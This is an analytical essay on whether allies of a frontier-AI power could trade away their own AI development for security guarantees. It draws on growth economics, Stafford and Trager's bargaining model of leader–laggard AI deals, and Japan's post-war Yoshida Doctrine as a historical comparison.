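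*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys earlier models and finds that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines without waiting for workers. The evidence for a research explosion is weaker than these results suggest. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this because a research problem can be divided into only so many useful pieces, but it still considers a research explosion probable.

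Fast growth makes even a short delay in getting AI models expensive for an ally. A country that gets every model a year late loses about 3% of its income when growth is 3%, 12% when growth is 13%, and 23% when growth is 30%. Only a badly threatened country would accept a 23% loss in exchange for protection.

### Who keeps the gain

The IMF comparison leaves out what an ally would pay for AI. In its model, AI is a free rise in productivity and nobody owns companies abroad, so no AI profits flow from Frankfurt or Tokyo to California. An ally's actual gain would be the 4.4% or 4.7% minus its payments to foreign suppliers.

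*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop whose participants thought these payments could be large. They expected rents to go mainly to AI-intensive firms and countries, since few companies can afford the computers and data that frontier models need. But the report also notes that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, which would be surprising if sellers firmly controlled the market. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that the big profits are in chips and memory, a good part of the rents already goes to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

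The weak-link model gives a reason to expect the owners of things other than AI to do well, because income shifts toward the tasks that remain scarce. In the two-task example, when markets are competitive, a task's share of income is Y/Yᵢ, or total output divided by the task's own output. If AI raises the output of the first task tenfold, from 2 to 20, total output grows by 82%, but the first task's share of income falls from 50% to 9%. Factories, clinical trials and skilled manual work therefore become more valuable if AI makes analysis and design abundant.

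Access to frontier AI alone might keep middle powers economically relevant, as long as AI companies compete on price, because these countries already own many of the scarce inputs. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, many so specialised that only a few firms make them.

The argument fails if AI replaces the scarce inputs too. A robot that learns a toolmaker's skill takes away the toolmaker's share of the income, and a country with cheap energy and good robots could rebuild the factory at home. The workshop participants expected capital to move to countries with reliable energy, favourable taxes and good access to data. Rich allies might gain from some of this, because the participants also expected robots to bring manufacturing back from low-wage countries.

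An AI company might also stop selling its best model and use it instead. A pharmaceutical firm that rents a model keeps the profit on the drugs it designs. But if the model's owner opens its own laboratories, the firm faces a competitor with better tools. Price competition among AI companies protects the firm only if one of them still sells an equally good model.

Access is also less secure than ownership. Leicht distinguishes three dangers for an importer. A supplier might raise its prices, though competition between suppliers can prevent this. It might ration its service to foreign customers, because it can use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers at home. Or its government might cut the importer off.

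### The best models or nearly the best

An ally loses more from a partial restriction if it needs the very best models, and Leicht thinks it may. When everyone uses AI, small differences in model quality could decide who wins a market, as microseconds already do in high-frequency trading, and could put whole national industries at a disadvantage. Government offices would also struggle if companies and lobbyists wrote regulatory filings and legal challenges with better AI than officials had for reading them.

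Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a short statement about countries such as Britain and Canada, takes the opposite view. It accepts that some military systems must be faster than the enemy's, but argues that in manufacturing, health care and shipping, a model close to the best brings the benefits if people use it widely. The workshop's conclusion that the share of tasks automated matters more than the gain within each task also suggests this, at least while the second-best model can do the same tasks as the best.

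Both sides describe real parts of the economy. A hospital that uses AI to plan its operations saves the same number of hours whatever model the hospital across the border uses. A trader, a litigant or a network defender benefits only by doing better than an opponent. Exporters fall in between, and Leicht probably overstates the danger to them. A country that is slightly less productive in every industry still exports, though at lower wages or with a weaker currency, so it loses some income but keeps its industries.

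Jones and Tonetti's economic model suggests that a lag in AI would reduce output only slightly until the best AI can do whole jobs that the second-best can't, when the lag would become serious. This is because doing an already automated task a little better adds hardly anything to output, while automating a new one can add a lot.

Defence is the clearest case of a contest, so it is where an ally loses most by using models slightly behind the frontier. This partly helps the proposed bargain, because the ally could get most of its growth from such models and rely on its protector's better ones in a war. Cyberattacks are an exception, because they reach banks and hospitals in peacetime, and a promise to respond to an armed attack does little against them. The protector would therefore have to share its best defensive models as well.

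### From income to armed force

A larger economy can pay for a larger army at the same tax rate. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 2%, after 20 years the first economy will be 2.65 times its original size (1.05²⁰) and the second 1.49 times (1.02²⁰). The first will then be about 1.8 times as large as the second. If both countries spend 2% of their income on defence, the first country's defence budget will also be about 1.8 times as large, and the second would have to spend 3.6% of its income to match it.

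The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, with the slower country always growing at 2%.

| Extra growth a year | Relative size after 20 years | Share of income the slower country needs to match 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 1.01 | 2.0% |
| 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.15 | 2.3% |
| 1 point (World Bank's second scenario) | 1.22 | 2.4% |
| 3 points (the example above) | 1.79 | 3.6% |
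| 11 points (growth held at 13%) | 7.8 | 15.5% |

These comparisons are extreme because they give one country the whole gain and the other none, and they stretch mostly ten-year estimates over two decades. Even so, the first three rows are not alarming, since several NATO members have raised their defence spending by more than 0.4% of income in a few years. The military case against forgoing AI depends on growth effects larger than most economists have estimated, or on AI changing weapons directly.

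A larger budget also takes time to produce a larger force. Ships and aircraft last for decades, so military strength depends more on total spending over the period than on spending in the final year. In the 5% and 2% example, the faster-growing country spends only 1.4 times as much over the 20 years. Wages rise with productivity, so it also has to pay its soldiers more, which makes its advantage greater in equipment than in people.

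AI may move tax revenue towards the countries that build it, which could widen the gap. Barhoumi and colleagues expect governments to face higher spending on welfare and cybersecurity at the same time. A country that imports AI could therefore spend a smaller share of its income on defence even as its economy grew.

Growth also builds the factories and laboratories that armed forces draw on. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Shipping needed the marine chronometer, an accurate clock for finding longitude, and navies then used it to reach countries that had been safe from them. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser using nitrogen from the air, also let Germany make explosives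 without importing natural saltpetre.

A gap in AI may matter soonest in research. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research, over seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. An ally already relies on its protector for much of its military technology. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country, and the governments of the countries where that spending happens will have a claim on the results. They write that if AI speeds up science only for those with enormous computing power, other nations could face "military irrelevancy".

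They also give reasons for doubt. Nobody has yet measured AI's effect on science well enough to project it forward. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them in an interview that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, makes the fullest historical case for absorption. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He rejects the common view that it rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the monopoly profits. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory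 chips in the 1980s, but the United States stayed ahead economically because it put computers to use more widely.

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2023), a study of electricity. They argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but late, and favour those that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. Together the two works are somewhat reassuring for an ally that does not develop frontier models, provided it trains the engineers to use them. They make giving up AI altogether look much worse, because the country would lose the civilian industry that its forces would later need.

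Ding's cases are only partly reassuring. A nineteenth-century manufacturer could buy a machine tool, take it apart and keep using it after a quarrel with the seller, but an ally can't take apart a hosted model or keep using it if the provider cuts off access. Ding's cases also come from periods when people did the research. If AI does it, the leader may produce new inventions before anyone else has absorbed the last one.

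### What a slower ally needs and can offer

Suppose an ally and its likely enemy each spend $50 billion a year on defence, and the enemy's economy grows by 5% a year while the ally's grows by 2%. If both keep spending the same share of their income on defence, the enemy will outspend the ally by about $20 billion a year after 10 years and $58 billion a year after 20. The protector has to fill this gap, so the ally needs more protection every year.

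The protected country also has less to give in return. If its economy was a tenth the size of the protector's and the protector also grows by 5%, it ends up at 5.6% of the protector's size. The protector's exporters then have less reason to care about it, and its forces make up a smaller part of any joint effort. It would have to renegotiate from this position if the protector asked for more money or threatened to leave, which could happen even if the agreement was signed in good faith.

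The gap with rivals opens when allies hold back on developing AI and their rivals don't. It would not open under MIRI's proposal for a joint American and Chinese halt, because the rivals would stop too. An ally that keeps good access to AI also avoids most of the gap, if the IMF's figures are even roughly right.

One reply is that the protector's growth can make up for the ally's military gap. In the example, the ally starts with an income of $2.5 trillion and the protector with $25 trillion. After 20 years of 5% growth, the protector's income is about $66 trillion, and filling the $58 billion gap would cost it less than 0.1% of that. A protector with a clear lead in AI might also have better missile defences. It would then risk less by defending an ally, so its promise would be easier to believe.

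The reply is convincing about the protector's ability to help, but a lead in AI could also make allies less safe. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state has a motive to attack first if it expects AI to give a rival a sudden, decisive advantage. Allies that host the leader's bases or data centres would be obvious targets. AI might also help an enemy detect submarines. American nuclear retaliation, and therefore extended deterrence, depends on those submarines staying hidden.

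The protector's willingness is harder to rely on. Each year it could afford the ally's defence more easily but would gain less from it, and the ally could not make up the difference from its own budget. Geography partly offsets this, because an airfield or port close to a likely war keeps its military value even if the economy around it falls behind. An ally in the right place may therefore still have something its protector wants.

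## A formal model of paying a lagging state not to compete

A protector that rewards an ally for not building frontier AI may stop once the ally has fallen too far behind to change its mind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a similar bargain mathematically. The two states in the model are rivals, and the leader rewards the laggard with technology, as the nuclear powers did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model still helps with the case of allies because it shows when a leader has a reason to keep rewarding a laggard and when a laggard would do better by competing.

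### The rules of the game

Two states start with different stocks of AI knowledge, counted in whole units. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. A state that does research has a probability ν (nu) of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It also has a probability φ (phi) of causing an accident, which lowers both states' payoffs by λ (lambda) each. The state that is ahead then chooses how much of its extra knowledge to give the other. Technology that the leader has tested carries no accident risk for the recipient.

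Each unit of knowledge is worth α (alpha) in every later period, which represents the value of ordinary AI progress in anything from defence to marking homework. If only one state has a unit, it gets all of α. If two states have it, each gets half, so the leader loses half of a unit's value by sharing it.

Each discovery at the frontier also has a probability θ (theta) of producing transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ (tau) every period and the loser loses κ (kappa). Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take. A laggard can't win until it catches up, because the leader has already passed through the levels in between. Both states value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ (delta) of the same gain now.

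Without a deal, the two states usually race until one wins or the laggard falls too far behind and drops out. Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap constant, but it doesn't share the final breakthrough. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the deal ends permanently and the race begins.

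The leader gains the certainty of finishing first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

### A worked example

Stafford and Trager illustrate the game with δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. The expected cost of accidents, λ × φ, is 0.25 a period for each state that does research. They did not estimate these values from data.

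At this discount rate, an income of 1 in every future period is worth 19 today (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A shared advance is therefore worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 to the laggard, and losing the race costs it 4 × 19 = 76. In each period of the deal, the laggard expects to lose 0.25 from the leader's accidents. It has a 36% chance of receiving an advance and a 4% chance of seeing the leader reach transformative AI. The total over all future periods is

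(−0.25 + 0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76) ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ −2.4

The total is negative because the laggard is certain to lose the race in the end. The laggard accepts the deal only if competing would be worse. The table gives the same kind of total for each choice, assuming the leader decides just after making a discovery.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
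|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader defects |

Both states prefer the deal only when the gap between them is two steps. At one step, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking, so it prefers to race. At three steps, the leader will probably win anyway, so it keeps its discovery to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

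The Goldilocks effect depends on high stakes. If κ falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, because losing is less bad. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, so it refuses to share at any gap, even when it is only one step ahead.

In Bas and Coe's model of deals to stop nuclear weapons programmes, by contrast, deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or close to success, and least likely in between. Bas and Coe look at how close a state is to a bomb, whereas Stafford and Trager look at how far it is from a rival. Bas and Coe also let the other side impose sanctions or start a conflict, while Stafford and Trager's leader can only race. Bas and Coe argue that a state expecting a generous late offer will refuse an early one, which fits Choi and Lee's view that South Korea was holding out for better terms.

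### When ordinary progress is worth too much

Stafford and Trager find that a large lead prevents a race only when α is low enough. A laggard with little chance of winning then gives up or accepts whatever the leader offers, which they call the hopeless laggard effect. If ordinary advances are valuable, a state far behind still wants to do research for their sake, even though it has almost no chance of reaching transformative AI first.

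The leader might still pay the laggard to stop, since the laggard's accidents hurt both of them. For a leader with a very long lead, withholding one advance adds α/2 to its payoff each period, but the race that follows exposes it to the laggard's accidents, which subtract λ × φ each period. The leader therefore shares the advance only if λ × φ is at least α/2, which in the example means that α can't exceed 0.5.

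Keeping the other numbers fixed and changing only α gives four ranges.

| Value of an ordinary advance (α) | What can prevent a race |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A large gap, because a distant laggard gives up unpaid |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | A large gap, because the leader pays a distant laggard to stop |
| 0.5 to 1.03 | A deal, but only at a gap in the middle |
| Above 1.03 | Nothing, at any gap |

In the last range, the laggard rejects the deal at a gap of 1 and the leader rejects it at every larger gap. Raising the example's value of 0.9 by about 15% would reach this range and make the deal impossible. The exact limit depends on the other numbers, but Stafford and Trager find that, in general, no gap allows a deal when ordinary advances are valuable enough compared with the costs and risks of research.

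This is a precise version of the objection that AI is too useful to trade away. It also shows that AI's usefulness makes a deal harder for both sides, because the leader wants to keep the technology as much as the laggard wants to obtain it.

However, α matters relative to the cost of research. If a competitive project costs close to Leicht's $500 billion, most allies may fall in the lowest range, where a laggard gives up without payment. Such an ally has little to bargain with, since the leader knows the ally wasn't going to build frontier AI anyway.

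### Why payments stop

The simplest way to buy restraint would be to offer the laggard money. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and carry on with its research. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the laggard's knowledge stops growing while the leader's continues to grow. The laggard's threat to resume racing therefore becomes weaker, and the leader has less reason to pay.

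Suppose a laggard would drop out of any race once it was five steps behind. At a gap of 5, the leader can stop paying without consequences. At a gap of 4, the laggard knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it has a reason to start racing while it still can. The leader expects this and has less reason to pay at a gap of 3. The same reasoning can apply at each earlier gap, back to the start, in which case neither side signs the deal. This is a commitment problem because the leader would like to promise future payments, but both sides know it will later gain by breaking the promise.

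Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the gap between the two states constant. The laggard could always resume racing from the same distance behind, so the leader's reason to keep sharing does not weaken.

Money can still work if discoveries are rare, because even a lagging state one step from being cut off can expect many more payments. At ν = 0.4 the next discovery arrives after 2.5 periods on average, and at ν = 0.02 after 50. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which both kinds of deal work and others in which only money does. Only a technology deal works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

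Political scientists found the same difficulty in nuclear bargaining. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a talk abstract from Stanford FSI, explains that a state may build nuclear weapons because it expects to lose the ability to build them later. Its rival would like to promise lasting concessions but will break that promise once the state can no longer build the weapons. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* describes the stable version of this bargain, in which the state never loses the ability to build weapons and its rival has to pay for restraint in every period. An ally therefore has most reason to distrust a deal in which its protector buys its restraint once and for all.

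### A promise of defence as payment

Stafford and Trager do not model a security guarantee, but their reasoning suggests that if a leader offered one in place of technology, it would mainly reduce κ, the ally's loss from finishing second. An ally that trusts its protector has less to fear from the protector's transformative AI and would have help against anyone else's.

In the most generous case, the guarantee removes that loss entirely and lapses if the ally resumes research. An ally that accepts it and receives no technology loses only about 2.8, from the harm done by the protector's accidents. At a gap of 2, the ally would lose 4.7 by racing without protection, so the guarantee alone is enough to persuade it not to race. But if α rises from 0.9 to 1, the ally loses only 0.2 by racing and refuses the guarantee, although it would still accept shared technology. Once α passes about 1.13,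 it refuses the guarantee however far behind it is. Even full protection does not supply the ordinary advances that the ally would have made for itself.

Like regular cash payments, a guarantee does not advance the ally's knowledge, so the ally's threat to start building again worries the protector less each year. The protector could then demand more money for the same defence or become less willing to fight. In the earlier inequality, p would fall during the agreement even if it was high at the start.

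The comparison with cash is too pessimistic when the protector has other reasons to keep its guarantee. It may want the ally's bases, or fear that abandoning one ally would alarm the rest, and neither reason depends on whether the ally can build AI. The risk of abandonment is greatest for a new guarantee that a protector offers only in return for restraint on AI.

Offering an ally the use of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, is closer to paying cash than to sharing technology. Stafford and Trager mention it in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard, but don't analyse it. The ally benefits from ordinary advances while its access lasts, but doesn't learn how to make the next model, so its threat to resume competing weakens as it would with cash payments. An ally that also received older model weights and training methods would be in a stronger position. West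 Germany was in a similar position after it renounced the bomb, because it kept the means to enrich uranium.

### Cheating and the ability to restart

In the basic game, each state sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager also study a laggard that researches in secret. It can't use its discoveries openly, and an accident would expose it, but meanwhile it keeps receiving technology from the leader. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating and the deal fails. The deal survives if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are frequent or harmful enough.

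In the reverse case, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. The deal can still work if the leader must share one unit on a fixed schedule. But if a run of bad luck leaves an honest leader with nothing to share, the deal collapses because the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two AI powers and supports the claim that monitoring need not be perfect. In its main example, a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But the required monitoring effort grows because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. At the start, a cheating follower could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months; two years later, it could do so in under six. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months.

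Growing computing power matters for Stafford and Trager's deal too, because they assume that a laggard can return to research at full strength after any number of idle years. An ally that keeps building data centres to run foreign models might restart even faster than it could have at the beginning. One that lost its researchers and bought no chips would restart slowly, and even a regular supply of older technology might not keep its threat to compete credible.

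### Other suppliers, rivals and dangers

In the model, the laggard can get outside technology only from the leader, but a real ally can also download open models and read published research. Gan assumes that ideas also spread from leader to follower without any agreement, and in the main example this spread accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If older technology reaches the ally anyway, the leader has less to offer. The leader could share newer technology instead, but it would give away more of its advantage.

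Paying the laggard to stop guarantees the leader's victory in a race between two states, but not when a third is competing. The United States could persuade every ally to stop and still lose to China. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates that China's models are about seven months behind. Finke also considers a country outside an agreement that buys enough chips to catch up with its members, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. Such rivals give an American government less reason to pay an ally that is far behind not to compete, unless it fears accidents at the ally's laboratories or theft from them.

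In Stafford and Trager's model, accidents are the only danger the two states share, and each does a fixed amount of harm, after which play continues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that face a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk rises as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research, and neither firm can pay the other to slow down. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh find among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms hold back out of self-interest.

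If governments saw AI this way, a leader would need to pay its allies much less, but it would also have to slow its own development. Under Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader continues towards transformative AI at full speed, so an ally that feared the technology more than it feared a foreign monopoly would gain little.

The model fits allies worst in assuming that one state's gain is the other's loss. In the model, sharing an advance halves its value to the leader. But an ally that grows richer buys more of the leader's exports and can pay for more of its own defence, so the leader probably loses less by sharing with it. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study a case closer to the model's rivals, in which countries arm against each other and technology with both civilian and military uses passes from a leader to a laggard. A protector has less to fear from an ally's army and may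 even want it to be stronger.

In their conclusion, Stafford and Trager expect that minor powers under a nuclear umbrella, when forgoing technology, would accept risks that major powers would not. That is plausible for the risk that someone else cheats, since a protector can respond on the ally's behalf. But those countries would not necessarily accept the loss of income.

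## Japan's post-war choice of growth over rearmament

Japan is the best-known case of an ally that put economic growth ahead of rearmament. From 1951 it relied on American forces for its defence and kept its own forces small. Scholars later called this policy the Yoshida Doctrine, after Shigeru Yoshida, who was prime minister for most of 1946 to 1954. By the end of the 1960s, Japan's economy was the second largest in the non-communist world, after the United States.

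### How Yoshida answered Dulles

At the start of 1950, Japan had no army. Its constitution renounced war and armed forces, and American troops under General Douglas MacArthur still occupied the country. The State Department wanted an early peace treaty, but the Pentagon wanted to keep its bases. *Winners in Peace* (Finn, 1992) describes how Prime Minister Yoshida tried to satisfy both. In April he sent his finance minister, Hayato Ikeda, to Washington, supposedly to study economic conditions. Ikeda told Joseph Dodge, the Detroit banker who had designed Japan's austerity budget, that if the Americans hesitated to ask for bases, Japan would try to find a way to offer them.

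John Foster Dulles, whom President Truman had put in charge of the treaty, met Yoshida in Tokyo on 22 June and pressed him to rearm. Yoshida replied that world opinion would protect a democratic and disarmed Japan. The American diplomat William Sebald wrote in his diary that Yoshida "spoke in circles and parables". Yoshida's real objections were that Japan could not afford an army, that its people did not want one, and that its neighbours would be alarmed.

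Three days later North Korea invaded the South, and the United States soon sent all four of its divisions in Japan to fight there. On 8 July MacArthur, who had disarmed Japan, ordered Yoshida to create a "police reserve" of 75,000 men, which American officers organised along military lines. Japan therefore began to rearm before Dulles had negotiated anything.

Dulles returned in January 1951 and asked for at least a token contribution to the common defence. Yoshida said that Japan had to recover its independence before it could consider the matter, which Dulles thought "a puff ball performance". The two men then went to see MacArthur. Yoshida later wrote that he had asked MacArthur for help in advance, and that MacArthur told Dulles the free world needed Japan's factories and workers more than its soldiers. Finn found nothing to corroborate the story, and Dulles described the meeting as a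 courtesy call.

Yoshida could not put Dulles off for long. On 3 February, the Japanese negotiators handed over an unsigned paper that promised new land and sea forces of 50,000 men, separate from the police reserve, and a planning staff that would become the core of a general staff. *Deconstructing the 'Yoshida Doctrine'* (Hoshiro, 2022) notes that Yoshida hid the promise even from the leaders of his own party. Many of the details became public only in 1977, when a Tokyo newspaper printed them.

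### What the treaties exchanged

Japan signed a peace treaty and a security treaty in San Francisco on 8 September 1951. The peace treaty ended the occupation the following April, placed no limits on Japanese industry or armaments, and let Japan pay reparations in goods and services instead of money. The security treaty gave the United States bases in Japan. Dulles had told the defence secretary that an early draft would let American forces stay "anywhere we wanted, for as long as we wanted".

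The security treaty allowed the United States to use those forces to defend Japan but did not oblige it to. Japanese negotiators had asked for a firmer commitment, but Dulles had refused, citing a Senate resolution that required America's defence partners to do their share through "continuous and effective" self-help. The United States accepted a clear obligation to defend Japan only in the revised treaty of 1960. In the meantime, Japan had the troops themselves, about 160,000 on average during the 1950s, according to figures that Hoshiro reproduces. An invader would have had to fight them regardless of the treaty's terms. This fits Lanoszka's argument that allies judge a guarantee by the soldiers behind it.

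*The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth* (Sugita, 2016) argues that Washington cared more about its bases in Japan than about Japanese rearmament, partly because it did not trust Japan. In 1949 the CIA warned that a rearmed Japan might not use its forces against communism if it had strong economic reasons to come to terms with communist countries. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the British ambassador that the security treaty would protect Japan from communist attack and other countries from Japan.

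The United States also wanted to keep Japan's industry out of Soviet hands. Dulles said in January 1951 that if the Soviets gained the industrial power of Germany and Japan, America would have to spend and produce more to make up the difference, according to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. State Department intelligence analysts concluded that keeping Japan on America's side required both military security and economic prosperity. America's fear of losing Japan gave Japan a good deal of bargaining power despite its weakness.

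### The economic half of the bargain

In early 1950 Dodge's austerity budget had slowed inflation, but unemployment and bankruptcies were rising. Toyota was close to bankruptcy in June, when its union agreed to cut the workforce from 8,000 to 6,000. Then the Korean War brought large American military orders for trucks, tyres, textiles, coal, barbed wire and repairs. Finn puts the total at nearly $1.4 billion by April 1952 and about $2.3 billion by the war's end in 1953. Industrial and mineral production rose by nearly 70% between 1949 and 1951.

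The orders were especially valuable because the American military paid in dollars. Japan ran large trade deficits throughout the 1950s, and Sugita reports that American military purchases of about $500 million a year covered them until 1961. Japanese firms could therefore import raw materials and machinery before Japan's exports could pay for them. The purchases arose from the war and the American bases, and no one had negotiated them as compensation for Japan's restraint.

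The United States was more deliberate in helping Japan gain access to foreign markets. In 1955 it sponsored Japan's entry to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members gave one another lower tariffs. Britain, France and several other members used an escape clause to withhold those terms from Japan for years, which made the American market more important. By the mid-1960s, roughly 30% of Japan's exports went to the United States. Frankl (2001) describes Aaron Forsberg's *America and the Japanese Miracle* as a political history of how American policy affected this access. Forsberg argues that Cold War security policy played a large part in Japan's recovery, according to American Diplomacy's *A Cold War That Unleashed a Rising Sun* (2004).

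Japanese companies also bought foreign technology. Finn counts 27 technical cooperation agreements with foreign firms in 1950, 101 in 1951 and 133 in 1952. In July 1950 the American engineer W. Edwards Deming taught Japanese industrialists to control quality by statistical sampling. The government rationed foreign currency in a way that kept out most imported cars, so Japanese carmakers could learn with hardly any foreign competition. The United States was opening its market without insisting on equal access to Japan's.

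Japan might still have built a large arms industry. Washington allowed it to make weapons again in March 1952, and the main business federation set up a committee that planned for thirty divisions within six years. The Finance Ministry and the Bank of Japan objected that arms factories would take scarce capital from more productive uses. Sugita credits their tight budgets, which Dodge and Yoshida supported, with preventing rapid rearmament.

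### How much growth came from low defence spending?

Japan's output grew by an average of 9.3% a year from 1958 to 1968, and the boom lasted until the early 1970s. Defence spending peaked in 1954 at more than 2% of output, and under Yoshida about half of it went towards the cost of American forces. During the boom, Japan spent about 1% of output on defence, while West Germany, which also had American protection, spent around 3%.

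By a rough calculation, this difference could explain only a little of the boom. Suppose that Japan invested all of the 2% of output it saved by spending less on defence than West Germany, and that every 100 yen of investment raised annual output by 25 yen. The saving would have added 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, or one point if the investment had been twice as productive.

The economic historians whom Hoshiro surveys attribute Japan's growth less to low defence spending than to private investment, rising productivity, workers moving into more productive industries, and households buying more durable goods. Low defence spending helped keep the government in surplus, which added to the savings available for investment. These savings were useful in the 1960s, when firms were eager to invest. By the late 1970s, Japan had more savings than its firms wanted, so low defence spending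 no longer helped growth. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly with high military spending, while Japan stagnated after 1990 with low spending.

The alliance as a whole may have mattered far more than the money saved on defence. One estimate compares Japan with a "synthetic Japan", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before its relationship with the United States was consolidated. The synthetic Japan grew by only 3.6% a year from 1958 to 1968, and the difference in growth would leave the real Japan about 70% richer after ten years. The alliance probably does not account for all of this, because the comparison also captures anything else that set Japan apart in those years, including its own economic policies. It also cannot separate the effect of protection from that of markets and technology.

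### The AI bargain reverses the terms

Japan kept its growth when it gave up arms, but an ally that agreed to forgo frontier AI would give up some growth in return for military protection. In the inequality from the first section, Japan's forgone gain G was close to zero and may have been negative, since a large army would have cost money, while the economic benefits on the other side were large. Japan's experience therefore shows that a security guarantee can work well when it comes with economic opening, but it offers little support for the idea that a guarantee can replace economic gains.

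The contrast is weaker for an ally that can still use foreign models. But even that ally would get less than Japan did. A Japanese firm with a licence learned how to make a product and could then improve it, while users of a hosted model learn little about building one. The same distinction matters for current American offers of AI technology.

Licences and exports also made Japan a more valuable ally over time. Unlike the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model that is paid in cash, Japan was catching up, so the United States had more to lose each year by abandoning it. To reproduce this result, a protector would have to help its ally's industry advance in other fields while the ally stayed out of frontier AI.

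The protector would also need a reason to be so generous. The United States accepted an unequal trading relationship with Japan because it feared that a poor Japan would drift towards neutrality or the communist bloc. An ally that could plausibly turn to Chinese AI would have similar leverage today, while one without an alternative would have to rely more on its protector's goodwill.

### Was it really a doctrine?

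Yoshida never announced the doctrine named after him. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Masataka Kosaka praised Yoshida's emphasis on the economy. Masashi Nishihara coined the term "Yoshida Doctrine" in the late 1970s to answer the charge that Japan had no diplomatic strategy, and Yonosuke Nagai and the American historian Kenneth Pyle later popularised it. The term usually means that the American alliance allowed Japan to stay lightly armed, which in turn allowed its economy to grow.

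Hoshiro thinks scholars should abandon the term "Yoshida Doctrine". Yoshida's government spent a larger share of output on defence than the governments that followed, even though some of those were led by rivals who had called for rearmament. The evidence that Yoshida resisted American pressure also looks weaker than it once did. A famous example is Ikeda's visit to Washington in October 1953. The Americans asked for 345,000 troops, Ikeda offered 180,000, and the two sides agreed on no figure. But documents released in the 1990s show that the Eisenhower administration had already decided not to increase the pressure. Sugita also argues that a defeated country could put growth ahead of rearmament only because Washington acquiesced.

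These criticisms are persuasive about the later policy but go too far if they suggest that Yoshida had no plan. Finn reports that Yoshida told his advisers before the 1951 talks, "In fact there will be rearmament". The diplomatic historian Chihiro Hosoya concludes that Yoshida wanted to postpone it as long as possible so that the economy could recover. Yoshida was still asking for time in late 1952. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Dulles, 1952) records that his envoy, Jiro Shirasu, told Dulles that Japan could not build large forces until it had re-educated a public that the occupation had taught to reject them. Yoshida probably meant to delay rearmament. He did not plan for Japan to remain lightly armed for decades, and no one could have foreseen growth of 9% a year.

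Hoshiro also disputes the first link in the doctrine, from alliance to low military spending. A statistical comparison of many countries from 1952 to 2000 finds no reliable sign that an American alliance, or the presence of American troops, reduces an ally's military budget. This result isn't decisive, because the model predicts each year's budget mainly from the previous year's, so a small yearly effect can build up into a large one. The estimates imply that an American ally eventually spends about a third less than a similar country if the model uses one standard list of alliances, and about 50% more if it uses another. Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the gap between them shows that the data can't settle whether an alliance lowers military spending.

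### What the bargain cost Japan

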